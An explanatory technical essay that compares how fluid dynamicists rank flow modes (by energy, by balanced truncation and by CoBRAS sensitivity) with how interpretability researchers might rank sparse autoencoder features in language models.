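# Ranking data-driven modes: lessons from fluid dynamics for sparse autoencoder features

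## Flow modes, dictionary features and what a ranking is for

Modal decomposition is a family of techniques for describing a moving fluid with a small number of fixed spatial patterns, called modes, whose strengths grow, shrink or oscillate over time. A simulated flow may need 100,000 or more numbers to specify its state at one instant, but a handful of modes can sometimes approximate that state. Dictionary learning, a related technique for neural networks, expresses a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers hope that people can interpret the individual directions, unlike the individual numbers in the state. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is used mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behavior through its parts.

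Both techniques produce more components than anyone can use, so researchers have to decide which ones to keep. Fluid dynamicists have worked on that choice for decades, while interpretability researchers have mostly done so since 2023. How much interpretability researchers can borrow from fluid dynamics depends on how similar the two setups are.

### From snapshots to a reduced-order model

A snapshot is the full state of a flow at one instant, written as a vector x. Its length n is the number of grid points times the number of quantities (velocities, say) at each point. After subtracting the time average, a fluid dynamicist expands the snapshots in modes:

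x(t) = a₁(t) φ₁ + a₂(t) φ₂ + a₃(t) φ₃ + …

Each φⱼ is a mode, a pattern that stays fixed, and the coefficient aⱼ(t) gives its strength at time t. Many sets of patterns would do. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), which statisticians know as principal component analysis, picks the set that captures the most energy, meaning the mean squared size of a component. Taira, Brunton and colleagues (2017), in *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows*, give the recipe. Stack m snapshots as the columns of a matrix X, form the covariance matrix R = XXᵀ (up to a constant factor), and solve

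R φⱼ = λⱼ φⱼ.

The eigenvectors φⱼ are the POD modes, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the energy of its mode. If x holds velocities, this is physical kinetic energy. One then sorts the modes by eigenvalue, largest first, and keeps the first r, with r large enough that they contain nearly all of the total energy.

The sorting rests on a theorem that guarantees POD modes are optimal in energy, but not in any other respect. Berkooz, Holmes and Lumley (1993) state in *The Proper Orthogonal Decomposition in the Analysis of Turbulent Flows* that, for every r, the first r POD modes hold at least as much energy on average as any r members of any other orthonormal set, and that the coefficients of different modes are uncorrelated.

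John Lumley brought POD into turbulence research in 1967 as an objective way to extract coherent structures, the organized patterns that recur in a turbulent flow. Several mathematicians had independently suggested the same procedure in the 1940s and 1950s. The size of the n × n matrix R was an obstacle for large simulations. *Turbulence and the dynamics of coherent structures. I. Coherent structures* (Sirovich, 1987) introduced the "method of snapshots", which avoids this problem by using the much smaller matrix XᵀX. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XXᵀ, and each of its unit eigenvectors ψⱼ gives a mode φⱼ = Xψⱼ/√λⱼ. With 100,000 numbers per snapshot and 1,000 snapshots, the method replaces a matrix of ten billion entries with one of a million.

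The number of modes needed to describe a flow well varies greatly from flow to flow. Taira and colleagues give the example of a slow flow past a tilted flat plate, where two modes plus the average flow reproduce the wake very well. The Reynolds number, which compares inertia with viscosity, is 100 in that example. In another of their examples, turbulent flow over an airfoil at a Reynolds number of 23,000, the first four modes together hold only about 19% of the fluctuation energy.

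So far the modes only describe recorded data. To predict with them one needs equations for the coefficients, and the standard way to get these is Galerkin projection, which Smith, Moehlis and Holmes (2005), in *Low-Dimensional Modelling of Turbulence Using the Proper Orthogonal Decomposition*, work through step by step. Suppose the governing equations have the form dx/dt = f(x). Substitute the expansion for x on both sides, then take the inner product of both sides with one mode φᵢ. Because the modes are orthonormal, every term on the left drops out except one:

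daᵢ/dt = ⟨φᵢ, f(a₁φ₁ + … + aᵣφᵣ)⟩.

Truncating the sum at r modes gives a reduced-order model, with r ordinary differential equations in place of n. Its weakness is that it omits the effect of the discarded modes on the retained ones. According to Smith and colleagues, the first such model of a specific turbulent flow kept five modes of a boundary layer (the fluid next to a wall), chosen by energy. Its builders had to add a term for the energy that those five would have passed on to the rest. The model then produced irregular bursts, which they interpreted as the cycle of bursts and sweeps that experimenters see near walls.

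### From activations to a dictionary

A transformer, the current kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Its internal state at a given layer and token position is a fixed-length list of numbers called the activation vector, which corresponds to one snapshot of a flow. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use in experiments.

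An SAE is a second, separate network that takes in an activation vector x and tries to rebuild it through a bottleneck. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard form as an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are parameters that training adjusts. If dⱼ stands for column j of W_dec, the second line becomes x̂ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, which has the same shape as the expansion in flow modes. The number zⱼ is the activation of feature j and the vector dⱼ is its decoder direction. (Some researchers say "latent" for a dictionary entry and reserve "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. Below, "feature" means the dictionary entry, with no promise that the model uses it.)

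Training minimizes the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the weight α sets how strongly. The penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large. The TopK variant that Gao and colleagues recommend avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each token. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. About 7% of those features were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, the dead share could reach 90%.

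Principal component analysis of GPT-2 small can return at most 768 directions, one for each dimension of the activation vector. The network may represent more concepts than that, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks but warned that it was unclear how much would generalize to real ones. Two concepts that seldom occur together can share a single dimension, with positive values representing one and negative values the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for this case. As the two concepts become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. To allow for superposition, sparse autoencoders use dictionaries with more entries than the activation vector has dimensions.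 One that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has 131,072 features, about 170 for every dimension.

Researchers have challenged the case for learned dictionaries in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that a transformer's neurons, the individual units inside its feed-forward sublayers, are as sparse a set of components as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. If they are right, an SAE may often be unnecessary. Researchers would still need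 a ranking, though, because a large model also has a great many neurons.

### Where the comparison is loose

The two expansions look alike on paper, but POD modes have properties that SAE features lack, and the ordering by energy depends on them.

POD modes are orthogonal, so each coefficient is a single inner product, aⱼ = ⟨x, φⱼ⟩. Discarding one mode leaves the other coefficients unchanged, and the energies of the modes add up exactly to the energy of the data. These properties don't hold for decoder directions, because they overlap. If two features have decoder directions of length one with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and both are active with strength 1, each contributes a squared length of 1 separately. Their sum has squared length 3, and the extra 1 comes from the overlap. A feature's share of the energy therefore depends on a convention for dividing up these cross terms. Deleting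 one feature also changes the best activations for its neighbors.

POD modes are also complete. Smith and colleagues note that the full set, including modes with zero energy, can represent any state. An SAE has far more features than the layer has dimensions, but it still reconstructs activations imperfectly because only a few features can be active at a time. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions worsened as much as if it had been trained with only 10% of the compute. So even a perfect ranking of the features would cover only part of what the layer contains.

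A POD coefficient also takes both positive and negative values and is rarely exactly zero, whereas a feature's activation is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest. Features with the same energy, or mean square activation, can therefore fire at quite different rates and strengths. For example, a feature that fires on one token in 100 with strength 1 has the same energy as one that fires on one token in 10,000 with strength 10.

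SAE features have no inherent order, unlike POD modes, which can be ranked by their eigenvalues. Shuffling the entries of an ordinary SAE dictionary doesn't change the loss. There are partial exceptions. On a single token, the active features can be sorted by activation, and Gao and colleagues found that adding them back in that order progressively rebuilds the vector, up to roughly the k used in training. But the order differs from token to token. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary (the first few entries, then a longer run that includes them, and so on) so that each can reconstruct the activation by itself. This puts early entries ahead of late ones, but only in coarse blocks.

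A different kind of gap concerns time. The same law f governs a flow at every instant, and a simulation can run for as long as the computer budget allows. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and then it stops. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, propose to treat depth as time anyway. They follow one token position from layer to layer and write

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + u_ℓ + m(x_ℓ + u_ℓ),

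where u_ℓ is the contribution of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens and counts as an outside input, and m is the feed-forward sublayer. With this step the mathematics of dynamical systems becomes available. The price is that m in fact differs between layers, so a single law fitted across depth has to average over them.

Dhor and Chen also point out that the SAE objective concerns the activations of one layer, with no reference to the layers before or after. POD similarly describes which states of a flow occur but not their order, so shuffling the snapshots changes neither the covariance matrix R nor the POD modes.

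Fluid dynamics and interpretability can compute gradients in much the same way. To find how a later quantity depends on a flow's present state, researchers linearize the simulation and run its adjoint, a companion calculation that goes backward in time. A single adjoint run gives the sensitivity of one output to every component of the state. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, does the same for a network's layers. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, collected gradients of this kind for a simulated jet with 100,000 state variables, so the method is practical for large systems. Interpretability researchers may even have an advantage, because anyone who has a model's weights can backpropagate through it, while Taira and colleagues observe that adjoint information is usually unavailable for experimental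 measurements. In both fields, a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a component may be too large a change.

### Uses that call for different orders

The oldest use of a ranking is compression, where one stores a few coefficients and rebuilds the state from them. For forecasting, as in a reduced-order model, the retained components must also predict what comes next. For control, the ranking is used to choose which components to push. In a flow, this may mean using actuators to calm the wake behind a wing. In a language model, it is called steering and typically means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model writes. For explanation, the ranking should identify the components that produced a particular behavior. Anthropic (2023), in an early study of dictionary learning on a language model, described finding the correct components to analyze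 as the first step toward understanding a network.

A more modest use of a ranking is also to decide what a person should look at first. At one minute per feature, reading a dictionary of 16 million features would take about thirty years nonstop. Some ordering is unavoidable, even if it is only the order in which the features are stored.

These uses can require different rankings even in a small system. Suppose a state has three orthogonal directions A, B and C with uncorrelated coefficients a, b and c, and the quantity of interest one step later is y = 0.3a + 2b + 5c.

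| Direction | Energy (variance) | Change in y from a push of size 1 | Variance contributed to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.3 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 36 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 25 |

An engineer who can store only one coefficient and wants to reconstruct the state should keep A, which holds 91% of the energy. A is the worst choice for predicting y, because it accounts for 13% of the variance of y, while B accounts for 51%. C is the direction that moves y with the smallest push, although it holds the least energy. The rankings differ because the three columns measure different things, not because of measurement error or bad statistics.

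Something similar has happened in a real model. Training an SAE to minimize squared error encourages it to use features for high-variance directions, whether or not the model relies on them. Shi and colleagues describe a case from 2024 work by Dan Braun and colleagues. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE also trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used two. Replacing the direction's value with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the output. This is a single case study, but it shows that a preference for energy can shape a dictionary before anyone ranks it, so even a better ranking criterion would be applied to features that were selected for energy.

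The rankings in use fall into three families. Energy rankings order components by their size in the data. POD eigenvalues are the standard example, and the nearest equivalents for an SAE are how strongly and how often a feature activates. Fluid dynamicists know the limits of energy rankings well. In *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition*, Ilak and Rowley (2007) attribute these limits to the fact that the most energetic modes are not always the most dynamically significant.

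Rankings by downstream effect order components by how much changing them now changes what happens later. Researchers compute this effect with adjoint simulations in flows, and with gradients or ablation in language models. Ablation means setting a feature's activation to zero and measuring the change in the output. The last two columns of the table are both rankings by effect, but they order B and C differently because one measures the effect of a standard push and the other weights that effect by how much the component actually varies. A researcher who reports a ranking by effect has to say which of the two it is.

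Rankings by dynamics order components by how they behave over time, such as whether they grow, how fast they decay and at what frequency they oscillate. The standard tool in fluid dynamics is dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear map from each snapshot to the next. For a transformer, the analogous property would be how a component persists or changes from layer to layer. These rankings need the states in sequence, so they can't be computed from shuffled snapshots or from the activations of a single layer.

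## Ranking flow modes by energy and by sensitivity

The theorem that proves POD modes are optimal in energy also proves they are optimal for reconstruction. If we keep the first r modes, the mean squared error of the rebuilt snapshots is λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …, the smallest possible with any r patterns. The theorem guarantees nothing about forecasts, because its proof does not use the law f.

How much a discarded mode would have affected the retained ones depends on the size of its coefficient and on how strongly it couples to them. Ranking by energy accounts only for the size. Taira and colleagues warn that low-energy modes may matter to the dynamics, and that removing them can disrupt the quadratic terms in the equations enough to make a model unstable in the long run.

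Strong couplings are common in shear flows, where neighboring layers of fluid move at different speeds. The linearized equations of such a flow are often non-normal, meaning their eigenvectors are not orthogonal. A small disturbance can then grow greatly before it decays, even though each eigenvector by itself only decays. The part of the state that starts the growth may hold almost none of the energy.

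### Early warnings: cavity noise and the shift mode

Air flowing over an open cavity can produce a loud tone. Vortices strike the downstream edge and produce sound, which travels upstream and sets off the next vortices. The sound waves carry little energy, but the cycle would not repeat without them. Ilak and Rowley give a cavity's acoustic modes as their example of dynamically important modes that an energy ranking puts too low. *On the choice of norm for modeling compressible flow dynamics* (2002) gives a similar warning. For a jet at 0.9 times the speed of sound, a few modes represented the motion near the nozzle fairly well but represented the radiated sound poorly. For a cavity, different definitions of energy led to different reduced-order models. Rowley, Colonius and Murray addressed this problem in *Model Reduction for Compressible Flows using POD and Galerkin Projection* with an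 energy that includes thermodynamic variables as well as velocities, because both drive a compressible flow.

The wake behind a circular cylinder is a second example of the limits of ranking modes by energy. At a Reynolds number of 100, the cylinder sheds vortices in a regular rhythm, and Taira and colleagues find that two POD modes capture 94.84% of the fluctuation energy and eight capture 99.97%. Eight modes can therefore store the flow almost perfectly, but Galerkin models built on such modes simulated it poorly. In a 1991 study by Deane and colleagues, the oscillations of a four-mode model grew slowly without limit, and the model improved with six modes. *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics* (2021) describes the early models as structurally unstable, which means that a slight change in their equations can qualitatively change their behavior.

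In 2003 Noack and colleagues supplied the missing ingredient, which they called the shift mode. Let u₀ be the time-averaged flow and u_s the steady flow, a solution of the equations with no vortex shedding at all. The shift mode is the difference between them, minus whatever the POD modes already cover:

φ_Δ ∝ (u₀ − u_s) − Σᵢ ⟨u₀ − u_s, φᵢ⟩ φᵢ.

As shedding builds up from the steady flow, the oscillation changes the average flow, and that change limits the oscillation. A model with no coordinate for the average flow lacks this limiting effect. Taira and colleagues report that the shift mode and the first two POD modes are enough to follow the wake from the steady flow to regular shedding. *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models* (2013) proves that the model with eight POD modes and the shift mode stays bounded from every starting point.

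Reordering the leading POD modes would not have produced the shift mode, because it is orthogonal to all eight of them. In snapshots like those of Taira and colleagues, it can therefore hold at most the 0.03% of energy that those modes do not capture. Snapshots of fully developed shedding contain almost no change in the average flow, because that change is already complete. The fault was therefore partly in the choice of data, but the equations can also be at fault. *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics* reports that a five-variable model of the same wake, with equations fitted to data, reproduced the transient better than the nine-mode Galerkin model.

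### Balanced truncation

Control engineers had a criterion that takes account of the dynamics well before fluid dynamicists could use it. Moore introduced balanced truncation in 1981 for stable linear systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx,

where u is an input, such as an actuator signal, and y is the output that the engineer cares about. The method combines two matrices, called Gramians, that describe how easily the input excites each direction of the state and how much each direction affects the output.

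The first Gramian comes from a kick. A brief unit impulse through the input puts the state at B, after which it evolves as x(t) = e^{At}B. Adding up the outer product of the state with itself over the whole response gives the controllability Gramian:

W_c = ∫₀^∞ e^{At} B Bᵀ e^{Aᵀt} dt.

Up to scaling, this is the POD matrix R for the response to the kick, computed without subtracting the average. Ranking the modes of such data by energy therefore ranks them by controllability alone.

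For the second Gramian, start from an arbitrary state x₀ and leave the input off. The output is y(t) = Ce^{At}x₀, and its total squared size over all later times is

∫₀^∞ ‖y‖² dt = x₀ᵀ W_o x₀, where W_o = ∫₀^∞ e^{Aᵀt} Cᵀ C e^{At} dt.

W_o is the observability Gramian. A direction x₀ with a large x₀ᵀW_o x₀ produces a large output later, even if the flow rarely visits it.

The rankings given by W_c and W_o both depend on the units of the coordinates. If x = Tz for new coordinates z, then W_c becomes T⁻¹W_cT⁻ᵀ and W_o becomes TᵀW_oT. Measuring a coordinate in units ten times smaller therefore raises its diagonal entry in W_c by a factor of 100 and lowers its diagonal entry in W_o by the same factor. The product W_cW_o becomes T⁻¹(W_cW_o)T, which has the same eigenvalues. The square roots of those eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates.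 When both Gramians are positive definite, some T makes each of them equal to the diagonal matrix of the σ's. In these balanced coordinates, the directions that the input excites most also affect the output most, and one truncates the directions with small σ.

For a large flow, the two Gramians are as unwieldy as the POD matrix R. Rowley (2005) avoided forming them with a version of the method of snapshots, which he called balanced POD. It has four steps:

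1. Run the simulation from the kick and store snapshots as the columns of X, scaled so that XXᵀ ≈ W_c.
2. Run the adjoint simulation from the output and store its snapshots as the columns of Y, scaled so that YYᵀ ≈ W_o.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ. This matrix has one row per adjoint snapshot and one column per forward snapshot, and the diagonal of Σ approximates the Hankel singular values.
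4. Form Φ = XVΣ^(−1/2) and Ψ = YUΣ^(−1/2), and keep the first r columns of each.

The columns φⱼ of Φ are the balancing modes, and the columns ψⱼ of Ψ are the adjoint modes. Substituting the decomposition shows that ΨᵀΦ = I, so each adjoint mode picks out the coefficient of its own balancing mode and ignores the others. One still rebuilds the state as x ≈ a₁φ₁ + … + aᵣφᵣ, but the coefficient is now aⱼ = ⟨ψⱼ, x⟩, where POD would use ⟨φⱼ, x⟩. Mathematicians call this an oblique projection. The reduced-order model is

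da/dt = ΨᵀAΦ a + ΨᵀB u.

Ilak and Rowley advise against finding the most excited directions first and then picking the influential ones among them. A direction that the input hardly excites may have a very strong effect on the output, and the first step would remove it.

Balanced truncation also has an error bound that concerns prediction. If G is the true map from input to output and Gᵣ is the map of the reduced-order model with r states, then

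σᵣ₊₁ ≤ ‖G − Gᵣ‖∞ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + σᵣ₊₂ + …).

The norm in the middle is the largest error that a unit-size input can produce at any frequency. The lower bound holds for every model with r states. When the singular values fall quickly, the two bounds are close together, so no other model of that size can do much better. POD eigenvalues give no comparable bound on the error in a model's output.

A sensitivity ranking can differ from an energy ranking even in a system with two uncorrelated variables and no dynamics. Suppose the outputs are y₁ = 0.01x₁ and y₂ = 5x₂.

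| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Effect on its output per unit | 0.01 | 5 |
| Variance of its output | 0.01 | 25 |
| Balanced singular value | 0.1 | 5 |

An energy ranking puts x₁ first because it has 99.0% of the variance, but keeping only x₁ loses 99.96% of the variance of the outputs. The balanced ranking uses the singular values of YᵀX, where X = diag(10, 1) contains the standard deviations and Y = diag(0.01, 5) contains the sensitivities. Here YᵀX = diag(0.1, 5), so x₂ comes first by a factor of 50. If x₂ is measured in units 100 times smaller, its standard deviation becomes 100 and its variance 10,000, which reverses the energy ranking. Its effect per unit falls to 0.05, so its balanced singular value stays at 100 × 0.05 = 5.

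### The channel-flow study

Ilak and Rowley compared the two rankings on water or air flowing between flat walls. They added small disturbances to the steady, laminar flow and followed them with linearized equations. This flow is a standard case of non-normal growth. Every small disturbance eventually dies out below a Reynolds number of about 5,772, but some grow a great deal first. The cause is a one-way coupling. If v is the velocity perpendicular to the walls and η is the rate at which the fluid spins about that perpendicular, the equations have the form

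∂v/∂t = (terms in v only), ∂η/∂t = (terms in η) − U′ ∂v/∂z,

where U′ is the slope of the steady velocity profile and z runs across the channel. A weak motion v can build up a strong η, and η has no effect on v.

Their first test was a single oblique wave at a Reynolds number of 1,000, in a simulation with 33,280 state variables. The POD modes came in pairs, and three pairs held 99.6% of the energy. A model with two balanced modes reproduced the frequency at which the flow responds most strongly. The two-mode POD model concentrated the response in a much narrower peak, and POD models with few modes also had peaks at frequencies where the real flow has none. POD models needed about ten modes to perform as well as a balanced model of the same size.

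The second test was harder and is better known. The researchers applied a localized force in the middle of the channel, at a Reynolds number of 2,000, and simulated the response with 133,120 state variables. The disturbance began as a traveling pattern and soon turned into long streaks that hardly varied along the direction of flow. The researchers computed the POD modes from 1,000 snapshots and then tested how well Galerkin models reproduced the growth and decay of the disturbance's energy.

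| POD modes | Type | Share of energy | Effect on the model's energy curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Constant along the flow | About 99.3% | Base model, inaccurate |
| 4–5 | Traveling pair | 0.40% | Almost none |
| 6–9 | Pairs | Under 0.2% together | Almost none |
| 10 | Constant along the flow | 0.025% | Large improvement |
| 11–16 | Pairs | Under 0.1% together | Almost none |
| 17 | Constant along the flow | 0.0074% | Further improvement |

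The first five modes hold 99.72% of the energy. A model with modes 1 to 9 was nearly indistinguishable from one with modes 1 to 3. Adding mode 10 helped a great deal, and a model with only modes 1, 2, 3 and 10 did as well as one with all ten. Modes 4 and 5, which the four-mode model omits, together have 16 times the energy of mode 10. Ilak and Rowley found this subset only by examining the modes carefully, and the eigenvalues gave no indication of it.

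Balanced POD needed no such search. Its first three modes captured the energy curve very well except for a short initial period, and even two modes did reasonably well later on. Measured by the error of the whole response, standard POD began to match balanced POD only at around 30 modes. Beyond that, standard POD did better because the balanced models could only be as accurate as their approximation of the output. The desired output was the entire flow field, which would require one adjoint simulation for every state variable, so the researchers replaced it with its first five or ten POD coefficients, a step they call output projection. The method therefore still used energy to summarize the output.

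Under either ranking, paired modes need to be kept or dropped together. A traveling pattern takes two modes, one shifted by a quarter of a wavelength from the other, just as a moving sine wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine. Keeping only one of the two made the models worse. In the balanced ranking, modes that belong together have equal singular values, and the theory guarantees a stable model only if the cut falls between unequal ones. With the ten-mode output projection, modes 4, 5 and 6 had equal singular values, and the five-mode model, which split that group, had a clearly larger error than the four-mode model. Cutting at a gap in the singular values is therefore safer than keeping a round number of modes.

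The traveling pairs were unimportant for the energy curve, but they produce two resonant peaks in the flow's response to a force oscillating at about 1 radian per time unit. Balanced POD needed ten modes to reproduce both peaks, while standard POD needed all of modes 1 to 17 and still had false peaks. An engineer controlling the flow at that frequency would have to keep the traveling pairs, even though someone studying energy growth could drop them.

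Ilak and Rowley also tested the models at a Reynolds number (Re) other than the one used to compute the modes. They split the matrix A into a part that doesn't depend on viscosity and a part proportional to 1/Re, projected each part onto the original modes, and changed Re in the small model. At a Reynolds number of 3,000, the POD model with modes 1 to 17 became unstable. The hand-picked model with modes 1, 2, 3, 10 and 17 stayed stable, but its energy had large peaks that decayed very slowly. Modes that had been harmless at the original Reynolds number now made the models worse. The three-mode balanced model stayed very close to the full simulation. The single-wave test gave a similar result. The 12-mode POD and balanced models both performed well at a Reynolds number of 1,000, but at 2,000 the POD model was unstable while the balanced model remained stable.

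### The same modes with different coefficients

The balanced modes are surprisingly similar to the POD modes. Ilak and Rowley found that the first three modes of each kind span virtually identical spaces. Rowley and Ilak (2006), in *Reduced-order models of linearized channel flow using balanced truncation*, had also reported very close subspaces, along with balanced models that were much better than the POD models. The gain must come mostly from the adjoint modes ψⱼ, which determine how one computes the coefficients from a given state.

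A two-variable system with the channel's one-way coupling makes the reason visible. Let

dv/dt = −v, dη/dt = −0.01η + 10v,

and start from v = 1 and η = 0. The variable η rises to about 9.5 by time 5 and then decays slowly. Over the whole response, v holds about 0.01% of the energy, and the first POD mode is almost exactly the η direction. To start a one-mode POD model, one takes the inner product of the initial state with that mode. The result is about 0.001, because the initial state has no η in it, and the model stays near that value. It misses the entire event.

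Balanced truncation to one mode keeps nearly the same pattern but computes its coefficient as roughly η + 10v, where 10 is the amount of η that one unit of v will later produce. The model therefore starts near 10 and decays slowly. It is wrong only at the very beginning, when it predicts a large η that has not yet appeared, and from about time 5 it matches the true η to within a few percent. The three-mode balanced model of the channel also had its errors at the beginning. Ilak and Rowley confirmed that the actuator's initial pattern has only a very small projection onto the leading POD modes but large coefficients in the first few balanced modes.

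A ranking can therefore fail in two ways. It may drop a pattern that the model needs, as happened with the cylinder's shift mode, or it may keep the right patterns but measure their current strength with the wrong vector. In the channel, POD failed mainly in the second way. Adding modes 10 and 17 compensated for this without correcting the vector.

The study's evidence is limited to linear models. Ilak and Rowley note that a real disturbance may soon become too strong for the linear equations to describe, particularly at higher Reynolds numbers. Balanced POD as they used it is not justified for a flow that moves far from its steady state.

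### CoBRAS, a version for nonlinear flows

Otto and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear systems with a method called covariance balancing reduction using adjoint snapshots (CoBRAS). Let F(x) be the list of all outputs over the next L time steps if the flow is now in state x. (The full method allows for inputs as well.) Two covariance matrices take the place of the Gramians:

W_x = E[x xᵀ], W_g = E[∇F(x) ∇F(x)ᵀ].

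The averages run over states along typical trajectories. W_x is the POD matrix, usually with the origin at a steady state. Each column of ∇F(x) is the gradient of one output with respect to the present state, so W_g is large in directions where a small change in the state now causes a large change in the outputs later.

A projection P of rank r splits the state into a part that one keeps, Px, and a part that one discards. The best available guess at the future outputs is then F̂(Px), the average of F over all states with the same Px. If the states have a Gaussian distribution, the error of this guess satisfies

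E‖F(x) − F̂(Px)‖² ≤ Tr[W_g (I − P) W_x (I − P)ᵀ].

The right-hand side is the mean squared size of the discarded part, weighted by the sensitivity of the outputs to it. Zahm and colleagues had derived a bound of this kind for general functions, and with random inputs it may need an extra constant factor in front. What Otto and colleagues noticed is that balanced truncation minimizes it. Write W_x = XXᵀ and W_g = YYᵀ. The trace then equals the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX − YᵀPX. The second matrix has rank at most r, and the closest matrix of rank r to YᵀX is its singular value decomposition cut off after r terms. So the bound can't go below

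σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …,

and P = ΦΨᵀ, with Φ and Ψ from the same formulas as in balanced POD, reaches that value. In the earlier example with x₁ and x₂, keeping x₂ gives a bound of 0.1² = 0.01, which is exactly the output variance that goes missing.

The match with balanced truncation rests on a transformation law. Under a change of coordinates x = Tx̃, the two matrices satisfy

W_x = T W̃_x Tᵀ, W_g = T⁻ᵀ W̃_g T⁻¹,

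where the tilde marks the matrices in the new coordinates. Stretching an axis raises the variance along it and lowers the squared gradient by the same factor. The Gramians obey the same law, and this is why the σ's again don't depend on units.

Otto and colleagues avoid computing a gradient for every output at every time step, which would take too much computation. They draw a random vector ξ with independent, unit-variance entries and compute the gradient of the single number ξᵀF(x), which takes one adjoint run. The covariance of these gradients is W_g. In practice, they make ξ nonzero at only one randomly chosen time step, and they can often reuse the intermediate results of the adjoint run as further samples.

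Otto and colleagues show that, without the adjoint, the sensitive directions of a large system can't be learned from a small number of state-output pairs. Suppose F is linear and depends on only r directions out of n. Almost any r random gradients determine those directions exactly. With s < n state-output pairs, infinitely many sets of r directions fit the data, and if s ≤ n − r, some of these sets are as far apart as two such sets can be. For n = 100,000 and r = 10, that means ten adjoint runs against nearly 100,000 forward ones. Real systems don't have exactly r sensitive directions, but if the eigenvalues of W_g fall off fast, the number of gradient samples required still doesn't grow with n.

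The researchers tried the method first on a system with three variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 20x₁x₃ + u
dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + 20x₂x₃ + u
dx₃/dt = −5x₃ + u
y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The variable x₃ has a small variance because it decays quickly, but while it lasts it amplifies the other two variables. If all three start at 1 and u = 0, x₃ decays as e^(−5t), and integrating the first equation shows that the presence of x₃ makes x₁ larger by a factor approaching e⁴, about 55. A two-variable model that leaves out x₃ cannot reproduce this effect. With 22 sampled states from two training runs, CoBRAS produced a two-variable model that was about as accurate on 100 new starting conditions as one from TrOOP, which uses gradient descent to adjust the projection until its model fits the training trajectories.

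Otto and colleagues' main test was the jet with 100,000 state variables, at a Reynolds number of 2,000. A small disturbance near the nozzle grows rapidly as the flow carries it downstream. They built 40-mode models by each method from 12 training runs and compared them on 25 new ones. POD had the lowest reconstruction error at nearly all times, as expected from its theorem, but its model failed to forecast the flow. Its energetic modes lay mostly downstream, so the model didn't capture the disturbance's growth. The balanced POD model, computed around the steady jet, followed the early growth but blew up when nonlinear effects set in. The CoBRAS model also captured the early growth and behaved plausibly afterward, but its predictions at later times were inaccurate.

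That last result reflects a difference between the two error bounds. The bound for balanced truncation applies to the output of the reduced-order model itself. The bound for CoBRAS guarantees only that the retained coordinates contain enough information to predict the outputs with some function F̂, and a Galerkin model may fail to use that information. Results for the jet support this reading. Starting TrOOP from the CoBRAS projection produced a model that was much more accurate at late times, whereas TrOOP started from POD got stuck after about 20 steps. A nonlinear version of CoBRAS, with equations fitted to the data, predicted the flow well even at late times using 15 coordinates. A fitted model on nonlinear principal components, an energy-based choice, did no better than a forecast of zero disturbance. However, CoBRAS Galerkin models with some numbers of modes blew up on the larger disturbances.

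### Extreme events

Some chaotic systems stay quiet for long stretches and then burst suddenly. Because the bursts are rare, they contribute little to the average energy, and their precursors contribute even less, so such systems are a severe test for POD. Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026) applied CoBRAS to three of these systems in *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, using a measure of the burst as the output.

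In the Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional flow driven by a steady, wavy force, the rate of energy dissipation has occasional spikes, or bursts. The first two CoBRAS patterns, φ₁ and φ₂, looked identical to the first two POD modes, but the reading vectors ψ₁ and ψ₂ were quite different, as in the channel. The burst states were scattered among the quiet ones when plotted by their two POD coefficients, but fell inside a ring of quiet states when plotted by their two CoBRAS coefficients. A simple classifier using two CoBRAS coefficients predicted bursts as well as one using at least eight POD coefficients. The leading CoBRAS modes also agreed with the mechanism that earlier researchers had found by a separate optimization. In a demonstration run, a controller prevented the bursts by pushing the two CoBRAS coefficients back toward the ring.

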